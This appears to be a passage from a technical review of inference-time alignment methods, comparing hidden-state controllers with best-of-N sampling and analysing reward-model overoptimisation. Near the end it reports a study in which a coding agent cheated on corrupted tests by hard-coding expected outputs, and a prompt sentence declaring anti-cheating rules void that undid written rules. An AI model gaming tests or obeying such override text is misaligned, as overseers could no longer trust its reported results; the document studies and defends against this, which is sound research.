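AISP's KL penalty, as noted earlier, equals $\sum_t \lVert u_t\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$. To see why, let $q$ be the noise distribution with mean $u$ and $p$ the one with mean zero. For a single token,

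$$\log\frac{q(v)}{p(v)} = \frac{2\,u\cdot v - \lVert u\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

Under $q$ the average of $v$ is $u$, so the average of this expression is $\lVert u\rVert^2/2\sigma^2$.

In practice, Kanai and colleagues nearly removed the penalty. To keep the weights numerically stable, they measured drift from $\alpha u_t$ instead of from zero, which multiplies the second term in the exponent by $1-\alpha$. They used values of $\alpha$ from 0.999 to 0.99999. With Llama3-8B on 100 SHP prompts, text sampled with the final edits had an estimated KL divergence of 90.6 from the base model, while the divergence for best-of-1024 cannot exceed 5.9. A stronger penalty reduced AISP's divergence to 3.0, but its reward fell from −2.13 to −3.37.

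AISP also includes best-of-N as a special case. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, all the weight goes to the plan with the highest reward. After one round the mean equals that plan, and replaying it reproduces the winning answer because the decoder always takes the top token. Kanai and colleagues prove this as a limit, but their algorithm returns the best answer it has seen, so a single round is best-of-32 at any $\lambda$, and any improvement over that must come from later rounds.

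### One edited answer against 1,024 samples

Kanai and colleagues ran RE-Control, best-of-1024 and AISP on 1,000 test prompts from each dataset. The first three columns of figures show the average reward when UltraRM guided each method. The last two show AISP's lead over best-of-1024, first with UltraRM guiding the search and then with another reward model, Eurus-RM-7B. All final scores come from UltraRM.

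| Dataset and base model | RE-Control | Best-of-1024 | AISP | AISP's lead, UltraRM search | AISP's lead, Eurus search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP, Vicuna-7B | −5.67 | −1.78 | −1.46 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| SHP, Llama3-8B | −9.28 | −2.38 | −1.39 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| SHP, Gemma3-4B | −9.97 | −3.43 | −2.39 | 1.04 | 0.67 |
| HH-RLHF, Vicuna-7B | −4.43 | −3.08 | −2.86 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| HH-RLHF, Llama3-8B | −7.54 | −2.62 | −2.45 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
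| HH-RLHF, Gemma3-4B | −9.00 | −2.60 | −2.18 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

RE-Control comes last by a wide margin, but it generated only one answer per prompt and didn't use the reward model during generation. The other two methods generated 1,024 answers per prompt, scored them all with the reward model, and kept the highest-scoring one. Almost any model's single answer would score poorly against the best of a thousand from the same model, so the table is weak evidence of how good the edits are.

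A rough calculation suggests a more useful comparison. Suppose a single unedited answer from Vicuna-7B on SHP scores about −5.7, which is what Kong and colleagues measured, and that the rewards of different answers to a prompt follow a normal distribution. The best of 1,024 draws from a normal distribution lies about 3.25 standard deviations above the mean on average. A gain of 3.9 points then implies a standard deviation of 1.2. The better of two draws lies 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-2 would gain about 0.7 points. In the 2024 experiments RE-Control gained 0.30. On average reward, then, two samples might well beat the controller, and nobody would need a thousand. (RE-Control's gain in GPT-4 win rate was much larger than its gain in reward, so the same conclusion may not hold for win rates.)

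### How far AISP improves on best-of-N

AISP and best-of-1024 use the same number of samples, which makes them easier to compare. In all the UltraRM settings, best-of-1024 with unshifted noise scored within 0.25 points of best-of-1024 with ordinary sampling. Adding noise to the hidden state is therefore a reasonable substitute for sampling tokens, and AISP's lead comes from shifting the mean of that noise.

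On SHP with Llama3-8B, AISP trailed best-of-N in the early rounds and overtook it later. When Kanai and colleagues stopped after 16 rounds, or 512 samples, AISP's lead over best-of-N on SHP under UltraRM was 0.35 for Llama3-8B, 0.51 for Gemma3-4B and only 0.03 for Vicuna-7B. On HH-RLHF, the lead had almost disappeared.

When Eurus guided the search and UltraRM only graded the result (last two columns of the table), AISP's lead shrank in all six settings and nearly vanished on HH-RLHF. This is another reason for caution, because part of AISP's gain seems to be specific to the reward model that guides the search.

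AISP's advantage is also modest when GPT-4 judges the answers. On 100 prompts per setting, repeated three times, AISP won more often than best-of-1024 in nine of twelve settings, tied in two and lost narrowly in one. For Llama3-8B on SHP with UltraRM, AISP won 51.3% of comparisons and lost 42.0%. Even if the repeats count as 300 independent comparisons, the standard error of such a gap is about 5.5 points, and only the two Gemma settings on SHP have gaps more than twice that size. Under the preference formula behind reward models, AISP's 0.99-point reward lead in the Llama setting implies that people would prefer its answer 73% of the time, but GPT-4 preferred it 55% of the time, excluding ties.

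In further tests, AISP beat best-of-1024 on three benchmarks whose final scores did not depend on a reward model or a judge. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems with automatic checks, AISP solved 41.4% and best-of-1024 solved 34.1%, a difference of 12 problems. With answers of up to 1,024 tokens, the figures were 43.9% and 39.0%. On GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems, they were 67.5% and 66.0%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, AISP led by 0.2 and 2.1 points on two measures of word overlap with reference answers. All the results favor AISP, but any one of these gaps could be due to chance.

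Kanai and colleagues also measured how often the noise changed the top-ranked next token, holding fixed the text AISP had written so far. In the early rounds it did so for about 10% of tokens, or roughly 13 in a 128-token answer, and the share grew in later rounds. This fits the algebra of last-layer edits, which have the most effect where several tokens have similar scores. A few changes can still produce a very different answer, because the model continues from each changed token.

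### SEA: reward gradients over the whole answer

*Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* introduces another rival, Simple Energy Adaptation (SEA). The argument for SEA starts from the fact that best-of-N needs many samples when the base model rarely gives a good answer. If each sample is good with probability $p$, at least one of $N$ samples is good with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. At $p = 1\%$, 64 samples include a good answer only 47% of the time, and reaching 95% takes about 300. SEA follows a gradient, so it does not rely on the base model producing a good answer by chance.

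SEA applies the gradient to the complete answer at once. The base model first writes a draft, and the software keeps the full list of token scores at every position. It treats these scores as continuous variables $y$ and repeatedly updates them all:

$$y \leftarrow y + \eta\,\nabla_y\big(\log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) + \alpha\, r(x,y)\big) + \epsilon$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\alpha$ is the weight on the reward (unrelated to AISP's $\alpha$) and $\epsilon$ is random noise. With small enough steps and enough of them, this procedure, called Langevin dynamics, samples from the ideal distribution $\pi^*$ for the KL objective. (In *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* the gradient term has a minus sign, which taken literally would lower the reward.)

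Text is discrete, so SEA has to approximate its gradient. On the forward pass, it feeds the top token at each position to the base model and the reward model. On the backward pass, it computes the gradient as if it had fed them a softmax-weighted mixture of tokens. This gradient comes from the reward model itself, and the end of an answer can influence its beginning. RE-Control's gradient takes less compute because it comes from a small value network, but RE-Control can't revise a token it has already written.

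The experiment with RE-Control used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had instruction training but no preference training. AdvBench is a set of 520 harmful requests, and a classifier measured the share of harmful answers. Chunk-level beam search, another baseline, starts with four partial answers, extends each by eight tokens in four different ways, and keeps the four with the highest reward-model scores. The best-of-N figures come from other experiments in the same paper, in which the unsteered model had matching scores.

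| Method | AdvBench, harmful answers | TruthfulQA, truthful answers | HH-RLHF win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 14.42% | 62% | 66.7% |
| Best-of-8 | 11.73% | 70% | – |
| Best-of-64 | 8.85% | 72% | – |
| Best-of-128 | 7.11% | – | – |
| Chunk-level beam search | 6.35% | 64% | 75.0% |
| RE-Control | 7.70% | 74% | 80.0% |
| SEA | 3.85% | 76% | 83.3% |

This is the most favourable result for RE-Control from any rival group, and it includes the unsteered baseline that the others lack. RE-Control cut the number of harmful answers from 75 to 40, far more than chance would explain. With one answer, it did about as well as best-of-64, which left 46 harmful answers, and best-of-128, which left 37. Neither count is clearly different from 40.

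SEA's lead over RE-Control is clear only on AdvBench, where it left 20 harmful answers. The TruthfulQA test had 100 questions, so a gap of two points is too small to show a difference. The paper doesn't state the number of HH-RLHF prompts, but all four win rates are consistent with a test of 60, which would put SEA ahead by two prompts. The paper also doesn't list the step size and number of updates it used for RE-Control.

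It is unclear how much of SEA's success comes from reward gradients. The full method runs four drafts in parallel, then asks the language model to rewrite the result, completing unfinished sentences and removing repetition. In an ablation on a 1-billion-parameter model, SEA reduced harmful answers from 66.0% without steering to 5.6%. Without the reward model's guidance, SEA still reduced them to 19.6%, while best-of-64 with the reward model only reached 43.9%. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* attributes this to the extra exploration from the random steps. The rewriting could be at least as important, because a model asked to tidy up a harmful answer may tone it down or refuse. A fair comparison would give the best-of-N and RE-Control answers the same rewrite.

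The same doubt applies to a comparison in which outside models judged the answers. With GPT-4o as the judge, increasing the number of samples from 8 to 256 raised best-of-N's win rate only from 70.7% to 74.8%. SEA reached 90.5% at a KL divergence of 3.9, close to that of best-of-128. Whatever explains SEA's score, best-of-N's small gain suggests that large values of N are wasteful in this setting.

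### Pref-CTRL against best-of-N and conditional steering

*Pref-CTRL* compares best-of-N with hidden-state controllers directly, using Hermes-3-8B on HH-RLHF. Each figure is a win rate against the answer people had preferred.

| Method | Llama judge | DeepSeek judge | GPT-5.1 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 85.3% | 78.9% | 72.1% |
| RE-Control | 85.5% | 84.0% | 73.1% |
| Pref-CTRL | 85.7% | 84.3% | 73.6% |
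| CAST | 86.0% | 79.9% | 74.7% |

Both controllers beat best-of-N under every judge, but only the gap under DeepSeek, about five points, is too large to be chance. More seriously, the paper never states N. Beating best-of-64 with one answer would be far more impressive than beating best-of-2. The average reward of the best-of-N answers would have helped readers estimate N, since it rises steadily with N, but the comparison includes only win rates. It also lacks a score for the unsteered model, so readers can't tell whether best-of-N improved on a single sample at all.

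CAST uses less compute than any of these methods. Lee, Padhi and colleagues designed it in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* to make a model refuse chosen categories of prompt, such as hate speech. Many HH-RLHF prompts ask for something harmful, so well-placed refusals may account for much of CAST's performance there. It would help less on SHP, whose prompts are ordinary Reddit questions.

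### Conflicting scores for the same controller

Three groups have reported RE-Control's average reward on SHP with UltraRM as the judge, and their numbers don't agree.

| Source | Base model | Answer limit | Reward, unedited | Reward, RE-Control | Diversity | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kong and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 128 tokens | −5.68 | −5.38 | 0.849 | 0.652 |
| Kanai and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 128 tokens | – | −5.67 | 0.843 | 0.654 |
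| *Pref-CTRL* | Vicuna-7B | 256 tokens | – | −2.65 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Kong and colleagues | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 128 tokens | −4.64 | −4.39 | 0.883 | 0.669 |
| Kanai and colleagues | Llama3-8B | 128 tokens | – | −9.28 | 0.836 | 0.559 |

The steered scores for Vicuna-7B span 3.0 points, and those for the Llama models differ by 4.9. In the original experiments, steering raised scores by 0.30 and 0.25 points. Differences in the controller's settings are unlikely to explain gaps ten or more times larger than these gains, unless the controller damaged the text. Random choice of test prompts can't explain the gaps either, because even if individual scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, an average over 1,000 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.16.

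#### A controller that barely acted

On Vicuna-7B, RE-Control scored almost the same in Kanai and colleagues' run as the unsteered model had in Kong and colleagues' tests. Diversity and coherence also agreed with the unsteered model's values of 0.845 and 0.657. The simplest explanation is that the two setups were alike and the edits in the later run had almost no effect.

Weak tuning would explain this. Kanai and colleagues tuned only the value network's learning rate and took the other settings from the public code, whereas Kong and colleagues had chosen the step size and number of updates for each model and dataset. Kanai and colleagues also used a three-layer value network, while the original SHP experiments used a two-layer one. If the three-layer network's output was flatter, the same step size would have produced smaller edits.

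A measurement on Llama3-8B supports this reading. On 100 SHP prompts, RE-Control's estimated KL divergence from the base model was 0.172 for a whole answer. A divergence that small means RE-Control changed the probability of any set of answers by at most 29 percentage points. The comparison with best-of-1024 therefore compared a thousand samples with something close to one ordinary sample.

In other tests, the edits were far too strong. With Eurus as the reward model on HH-RLHF, RE-Control's answers had coherence scores below 0.1 for all three base models, and diversity for Gemma3-4B was practically zero, so the text had collapsed into repetition. Eurus's rewards are on a much larger scale than UltraRM's. Kanai and colleagues widened AISP's $\lambda$ from tenths to hundreds to allow for this, but did not report a matching change to RE-Control's step size. Another baseline, reward-guided decoding,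 also gave an odd result. With Vicuna-7B on SHP, it scored −11.97 in their experiment and −5.65 in the original one, even though their search included weights small enough to leave the model essentially unsteered.

#### Two different Llamas

The small KL divergence also helps explain the conflicting Llama results. Edits that hardly changed the text can't have lowered the average from −4.64 to −9.28, so the unedited model must already have scored around −9 in the later experiment. Kong and colleagues specify Llama3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had trained to follow instructions. Kanai and colleagues write only "Llama-3-8B", the name of the version without that training. A model of that kind often wanders off the question, which would explain the drop in coherence from 0.67 to 0.56. Gemma3-4B, which also comes in both versions, had similarly poor scores (−9.97 and 0.556). The two groups' results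 match for Vicuna-7B, which exists only as a chat model. A difference in model version would fit all of these results, though they don't prove it.

#### Longer answers and different prompts

The high Vicuna score in *Pref-CTRL* probably has more to do with the answers' length. A limit of 128 tokens cuts many answers off mid-sentence, and a reward model may well score them lower for it. At 256 tokens, more answers finish. The lower diversity score is also consistent with longer answers, because longer text has more room for repetition. Doubling the number of updates may also have raised the Vicuna score, but the original 50 updates gained only 0.30 points.

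Length can't fully explain the difference, because the order reverses on HH-RLHF. There Vicuna-7B with RE-Control scored −5.41 in *Pref-CTRL* and −4.43 in the experiment by Kanai and colleagues, again under UltraRM. The two groups may have prepared the prompts differently. Kanai and colleagues repaired the public code's handling of HH-RLHF, while *Pref-CTRL* used the official code without mentioning a repair. The prompts printed in *Pref-CTRL* end at the user's last message, so they at least exclude the dataset's own answer. Prompt wording alone can affect reward more than steering does. In the original SHP experiment, one sentence asking for helpful and detailed answers raised Vicuna-7B's reward by 0.85.

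Scores can shift even within one paper. Kanai and colleagues report −2.62 for best-of-1024 with Llama3-8B on HH-RLHF and −5.07 for best-of-512. Going from 512 to 1024 samples should add about a fifth of a standard deviation, so something else must have changed between the two experiments. One possible cause is that their limits on prompt length and reward-model input depended on the graphics card used. An UltraRM average is therefore meaningful only alongside others from the same run, ideally including one for the unedited model.

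### What a test at equal compute would need

None of these comparisons gives RE-Control and best-of-N the same computing budget. An equal-budget test would fix the base model, prompt template, maximum answer length and reward model, and would also report results for the unedited model. It would tune the controller's step size and number of updates for the reward model in use, and the sampling temperature for best-of-N. The informative values of N are small because, at 100 updates per token, the gradient steps take about as much arithmetic as generating the answer a second time with a 7-billion-parameter model. The budget should also include the reward model's computation, because UltraRM-13B is larger than any of the models whose answers it scored.

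A comparison of compute also has to include training. On SHP, RE-Control's training uses 349,000 generated answers before the controller can be used. Best-of-N generates N − 1 more answers per prompt than ordinary sampling, so its extra answers reach that total after about 340 prompts for best-of-1024, about 50,000 for best-of-8 and 349,000 for best-of-2. A controller therefore makes more sense for a service with heavy traffic and a fixed reward model than for someone trying out a new objective.

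The two methods can be combined by sampling several edited answers and letting the reward model choose among them. Plug and Play Language Models tested this in 2019 and found that editing plus reranking beat either alone. If edited answers are better on average and still vary, best-of-4 with edits should beat best-of-4 without. If the edits make the answers more alike, it may not. Comparing the two would reveal more about the value of the edits than another comparison with 1,024 samples, provided that the final scores come from something other than the reward model that guided the search, such as human raters or tasks with checkable answers.

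## Stress tests: stronger optimisation and unfamiliar prompts

For most of the results so far, researchers tuned the controller's settings on prompts much like the test prompts. A harder test is to strengthen the edit beyond its tuned setting or run the controller on prompts from another source.

### Exploiting the value function or the reward model

The controller edits hidden states to raise a value network's prediction. That network approximates a reward model, which approximates human judgement, and an edit can exploit the errors in either approximation.

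An edit can exploit the value function by moving the hidden state away from the unedited states used in training, to a point where the network predicts a higher reward than the finished answer gets. The earlier example of a coordinate that the output matrix ignores is harmless because the prediction rises but the text stays the same. Other edits raise the prediction and make the text worse.

If the edit exploits the reward model, the finished answer gets the higher score but is no better, or is worse. A more accurate value network would not help, and might lead to such answers faster.

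Three measurements, taken while the edit gets stronger, can tell these failures apart:

| Predicted value | Reward-model score | Outside judge | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | The edit improves the answer |
| Rises | Flat or falls | Flat or falls | The edit exploits the value function |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | The edit exploits the reward model |
| Falls | Falls | Falls | The steps are too large and overshoot |

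The trend matters more than any single gap, because a judge and a reward model can give different rankings even when no method is exploiting either. In one earlier comparison, DPO had the best win rate and the worst average reward.

The controller already computes the predicted value at every token, so recording it would take almost no extra work. The published sweeps don't include it, which makes some of their results hard to interpret.

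### Larger steps and more updates

Kong and colleagues varied RE-Control's step size and number of updates separately, using Vicuna-7B and 1,000 HH-RLHF prompts. As the step size grew, average reward rose and then fell. The fall can't come from exploiting the reward model, because that model gave the lower scores. They attribute it to large steps making the control signal inaccurate. The steps may overshoot, with a gradient that is correct at one point carrying the state too far, or the value network may be wrong about distant states. The values the network predicts for the edited states would show which explanation is right.

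As the number of updates increased, reward rose, fell and then rose again, a less regular pattern than for step size. Kong and colleagues attribute this to the edit leaving one local optimum and approaching another. If only the product of step size and number of updates mattered, the two sweeps should have similar shapes over the same range. Their different shapes suggest that the path of the edit matters as well as its length.

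At the extreme, diversity and coherence fell to nearly zero, so the answers had become repetitive and unrelated to the prompt. Kong and colleagues take this as evidence of overoptimisation. If the second rise in reward came from such text, the reward model was giving higher scores to gibberish, and the edit was exploiting this. If reward was low when the text collapsed, the problem was in the value function. The same settings may well produce both failures, one after the other.

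Only one of the sweeps used an outside judge, GPT-4. In that sweep, RE-Control's win rate on HH-RLHF rose at first with more updates, and so more computing time, but eventually declined. Kong and colleagues attribute the decline to reward hacking. The decline confirms that too many updates make the answers worse, but either kind of exploitation could produce a falling win rate.

*Pref-CTRL* ran similar sweeps for its full method, using Hermes-3-8B on HH-RLHF. Average reward peaked near a step size of 0.5 and at 100 updates, the settings used in its main experiments, and declined at larger values. Rewards changed little near the peak, and *Pref-CTRL* concludes that its gains come mainly from the new training losses, not from the choice of settings. That conclusion is reasonable for small changes in the settings, but the sweeps did not include RE-Control, which could peak at different settings.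 They also measured only average reward, so they could not detect exploitation of the reward model.

The clearest sign of that problem is the earlier result that the margin loss alone raised Vicuna-7B's average reward on HH-RLHF but lowered its win rate under GPT-5.1. The win rate also fell under the other two judges, by 1.2 and 2.9 points. This matches the third row of the table above, although the changes are small enough that chance could explain them. Hermes-3-8B's win rate on HH-RLHF instead rose by 1.2 points under one judge and barely changed under the other two.

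### Overoptimisation in best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N can exploit the reward model, although it has no value function to exploit. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

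The gold score rose and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, the gain from best-of-N closely followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. The gain is largest at $d = a/2b$. Suppose $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$. The peak is then at a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 samples, and the gain returns to zero only at a divergence of 16, which would take some 24 million samples. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data on up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

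For reinforcement learning the curve was $d\,(a - b \log d)$, and both the gains and the later losses required much more divergence than with best-of-N. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimised, and the divergences in the last section (0.17 for RE-Control and 90.6 for AISP) can't simply be placed on the best-of-N curve.

Random error in the reward model explains only part of this. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, choosing the answer with the highest proxy score raises the true score, on average, by half as much as the proxy score. Drawing more samples never lowers this average gain. The true score declines only if the errors are worse among the highest-scoring answers.

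A hidden-state controller has less protection against reward model errors than best-of-N does. If the reward model's scores were pure noise, best-of-N would still return an ordinary answer from the base model, whereas a long enough edit in a random direction can ruin the text. Doubling N adds at most 0.7 to best-of-N's KL divergence from the base model. For small hidden-state edits, the divergence grows with the square of the edit's length, so doubling the number of updates roughly quadruples it at every token.

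#### Preference data as a ceiling

More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study an idealised problem in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the preference data contains $M$ comparisons and the KL divergence is at most $K$, no method can gain more than

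$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit and may exploit errors in the reward model. With $p = 1$, increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to a million raises the data-dependent part of the limit by only 21%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. In the idealised model, the limit applies to any method that learns about preferences only from those comparisons, so it would also apply to a hidden-state controller. Errors in the value function would reduce the controller's gain further.

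#### Recent failures and a penalty for unusual answers

Overoptimisation also occurs on tasks with checkable answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used a public reward model to choose among them. As the number of samples grew, accuracy peaked and then fell on all three benchmarks.

Their remedy, called caution, penalises unusual answers. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. Its error $e(x,y)$ tends to be larger on answers unlike those in its training data, so they select the answer with the highest value of

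$$r(x,y) - \lambda\, e(x,y)$$

The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column ignores the reward model and picks the answer with the smallest error.

| Benchmark | Reward model, best N | Reward model, N = 512 | Reward model with penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

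The penalty helped on every benchmark, even though its network was trained only on GSM8K questions. On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model worked even better. These are therefore cases of heavy optimisation against a poor reward model, and with a better one, performance might decline much later or less steeply.

Theoretical results are consistent with this. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which best-of-N's shortfall from the ideal grows at least as fast as the reward model's error times $\sqrt{N}$. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward from best-of-N either moves in only one direction as N grows or reverses direction exactly once. When it rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold.

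With a single turning point, the best N is easy to find from some true-reward scores. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these from a language model judge or a reward model too expensive for everyday use. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, uses the scores to compute where further optimisation stops raising true reward. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-N, which picks one of the N answers at random, favouring those with higher proxy scores. In a synthetic test where the proxy was wrong only about the top 5% of answers, the tuned softer version achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50.

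Fine-tuning can also cause overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that GPT-4 win rates for DPO and similar methods follow the curve Gao and colleagues reported for reinforcement learning, although these methods train no separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not remove the effect.

### How well the controllers' defences work

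Small steps mainly protect against errors in the value function, which is most reliable near the hidden states it was trained on. With Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF, RE-Control computes the first of its 30 gradients at an unedited hidden state and the other 29 at edited ones. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar problem in an earlier method for choosing actions, which took its gradient at noisy, unfinished actions even though its value function had been trained only on finished ones.

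The distance each step moves the hidden state depends on the scale of the rewards, which probably explains why Kanai and colleagues got collapsed text with Eurus. Limiting the length of the edit, or dividing the gradient by its length, would remove this dependence, but a short edit could still go in a bad direction.

Evidence from reinforcement learning suggests that Kong and colleagues lost little by leaving the squared-norm penalty out of the update loop. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty, like early stopping, ended the optimisation sooner but did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

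Pref-CTRL's regulariser seems to offset a problem caused by the margin loss. For Vicuna-7B on HH-RLHF, adding the regulariser reversed the drop in win rates under all three judges. But it acts only during training and does not constrain the edited state to stay near familiar ones during generation.

Choosing the settings on validation prompts is the most useful of these defences, but how well it works depends on what the validation measures. Kong and colleagues maximise the sum of reward, diversity and coherence. Average reward would usually reveal that an edit is exploiting the value function, and diversity and coherence would reveal a collapse into repetition. But a fluent, on-topic answer that exploits the reward model would score well on all three. Having an outside judge score a few hundred validation answers at each setting would catch most of these cases, as long as a different judge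 evaluates the final system.

HedgeTune can't be applied directly, because it assumes that the proxy reward keeps rising as optimisation gets stronger. In RE-Control's sweep, the proxy reward rose, fell and rose again. Testing a grid of settings is therefore safer than searching for a single peak. The grid should include zero updates, which *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) recommends when the value function extrapolates badly. That paper's method also follows value gradients at test time, and with zero updates it reduces to best-of-N.

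A controller could also use the penalty from Yu and colleagues. A small network trained on the base model's ordinary hidden states would have a larger error on unusual ones, and the controller could subtract that error from the predicted value before computing the gradient. Unlike a fixed number of updates, this penalty would allow long edits that stay among ordinary states and discourage even short edits that lead to unusual ones. Neither Kong and colleagues nor *Pref-CTRL* tested it. Because the edit would also be optimised to keep the network's error small, it might reach unusual states where that error happens to be small.

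### Prompts from other datasets

Settings that work on validation prompts may fail on different ones. Kong and colleagues tested this on HarmfulQA, a set of 1,960 harmful questions, using the value function they had trained on HH-RLHF. They had GPT-4 compare each method's answers with the base model's rather than report average reward, because they expected the reward model to be inaccurate on unfamiliar data. RE-Control with a helpful prompt had the highest win rate on both Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, ahead of the other methods with the same kind of prompt.

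That is encouraging, because the value function learned from a reward model that may be unreliable on these questions. But HH-RLHF also contains many harmful requests, so HarmfulQA is only moderately unfamiliar. The win rate also doesn't show how many answers are safe, since an answer can beat the base model's and still be harmful. The AdvBench test in the last section counted harmful answers directly, and RE-Control roughly halved their number.

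*Pref-CTRL* tested its method on two other datasets without retraining the value function. PKU-SafeRLHF covers 19 categories of harm, and Nectar contains ranked answers from various language models. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Judge | RE-Control | Pref-CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama | 81.0 | 83.0 |
| SHP | PKU-SafeRLHF | DeepSeek | 73.0 | 75.0 |
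| HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama | 78.0 | 80.0 |
| HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | DeepSeek | 65.0 | 67.0 |
| HH-RLHF | Nectar | Llama | 30.7 | 32.3 |
| HH-RLHF | Nectar | DeepSeek | 33.7 | 35.7 |

Pref-CTRL gains about two points in every row. The paper describes test sets of 1,000 prompts, but the unrounded Nectar figures are multiples of a third of a point, which fits 300 prompts better. A two-point gain would then be about six prompts, which could easily be chance. Even with 1,000 prompts, it would be only about one standard error. Every row shows a gain, but the two rows in each pair are two judges' ratings of the same answers, so there are only three separate comparisons.

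Like the paper's main results, the table has no unsteered model for comparison, so the win rates on Nectar may be low only because its reference answers are better. Surprisingly, the value functions trained on Reddit questions scored higher on PKU-SafeRLHF than those trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset about harmlessness. This may be due to chance, but the results provide no evidence that training on similar prompts helped.

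### Adversarial prompts

The harmful questions in HarmfulQA and PKU-SafeRLHF weren't written to defeat a controller. An attacker with access to the value network could search for prompts that make it assign high values to harmful continuations. The controller would then push the model towards harmful answers. Neither Kong and colleagues nor *Pref-CTRL* tested such an attack.

The closest test is of a related method from *BarrierSteer*, in which Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) train a nonlinear network to classify hidden states as safe or unsafe. When a state is classified as unsafe, their controller uses a formula, rather than repeated gradient steps, to compute a correction towards the boundary between the two classes. They tested it on four model families against ten kinds of adversarial attack, and report that it substantially reduced the attacks' success while preserving performance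 on general knowledge and mathematics questions.

This shows that a learned, nonlinear function of the hidden state can guide useful edits under attack. It doesn't show that RE-Control would withstand the same attacks, because the methods differ in two ways. BarrierSteer is trained on labelled examples of unsafe answers, whereas RE-Control is trained only on answers the base model happens to give. BarrierSteer also leaves a state alone if the network classifies it as safe, while RE-Control keeps editing to increase the reward. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that their safety guarantees hold only if the network has learned the right boundary.

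### Long tasks and reasoning models

The tests of RE-Control and Pref-CTRL cover only short single replies, and *Pref-CTRL* notes that longer or multi-turn conversations may need further changes. If edits add 0.01 to the KL divergence at each token, the total reaches 100 over 10,000 tokens of reasoning. A setting that is safe for short replies could therefore be far too strong for a reasoning model.

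In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (October 2026), Meek, Cox and colleagues tested simpler edits, without a learned value function, on tasks of realistic length. They used Qwen3.5-27B as a coding agent, with runs of up to 120 turns. Some tasks had corrupted tests that no honest solution could pass. The edits aimed to stop reward hacking, which here means that the model itself cheats, for instance by hard-coding the expected outputs.

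To find a direction for cheating, Meek and colleagues compared activations from passages where the model planned a hack with those where it declined one. They then edited the hidden state $h$ at layer 35 during the model's reasoning. One edit was a fixed shift, as in static steering. The other was a cap, which acts only when the state's projection onto the direction $v$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

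$$h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\; v \cdot h - \tau)\, v$$

With a threshold of −8, a state at −3 moves back by 5, and a state at −10 stays where it is. The researchers also optimised a vector directly to make honest statements more likely and cheating ones less likely. Each row below covers 60 runs on corrupted tasks and 60 on the original versions. "Honest submission" means the model handed in a solution without cheating.

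| Intervention | Cheated | Submitted honestly | Solved original task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 60% | 75% |
| Written rules against cheating | 2% | 78% | 77% |
| Cap at −8 | 3% | 72% | 77% |
| Cap at −16 | 0% | 85% | 73% |
| Fixed shift of −6 | 0% | 78% | 77% |
| Optimised fixed shift of 16 | 0% | 92% | 82% |

Both kinds of edit nearly eliminated cheating without a clear loss of ability, so edits to hidden states can work over long tasks. But the state-dependent cap did no better than a fixed shift. Meek and colleagues say the cap's advantage is that it disturbs the model's activations less, which should reduce the risk of side effects. The differences in solve rates are too small to confirm this, since each has a margin of error of roughly ten points.

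The written rules worked about as well as steering until the researchers added a sentence to the user's prompt saying that any rule preventing the model from passing the tests did not apply. This addition undid most of the improvement. The researchers did not run the same attack on a steered model, so the result shows a weakness of prompting but doesn't establish that steering is more robust.

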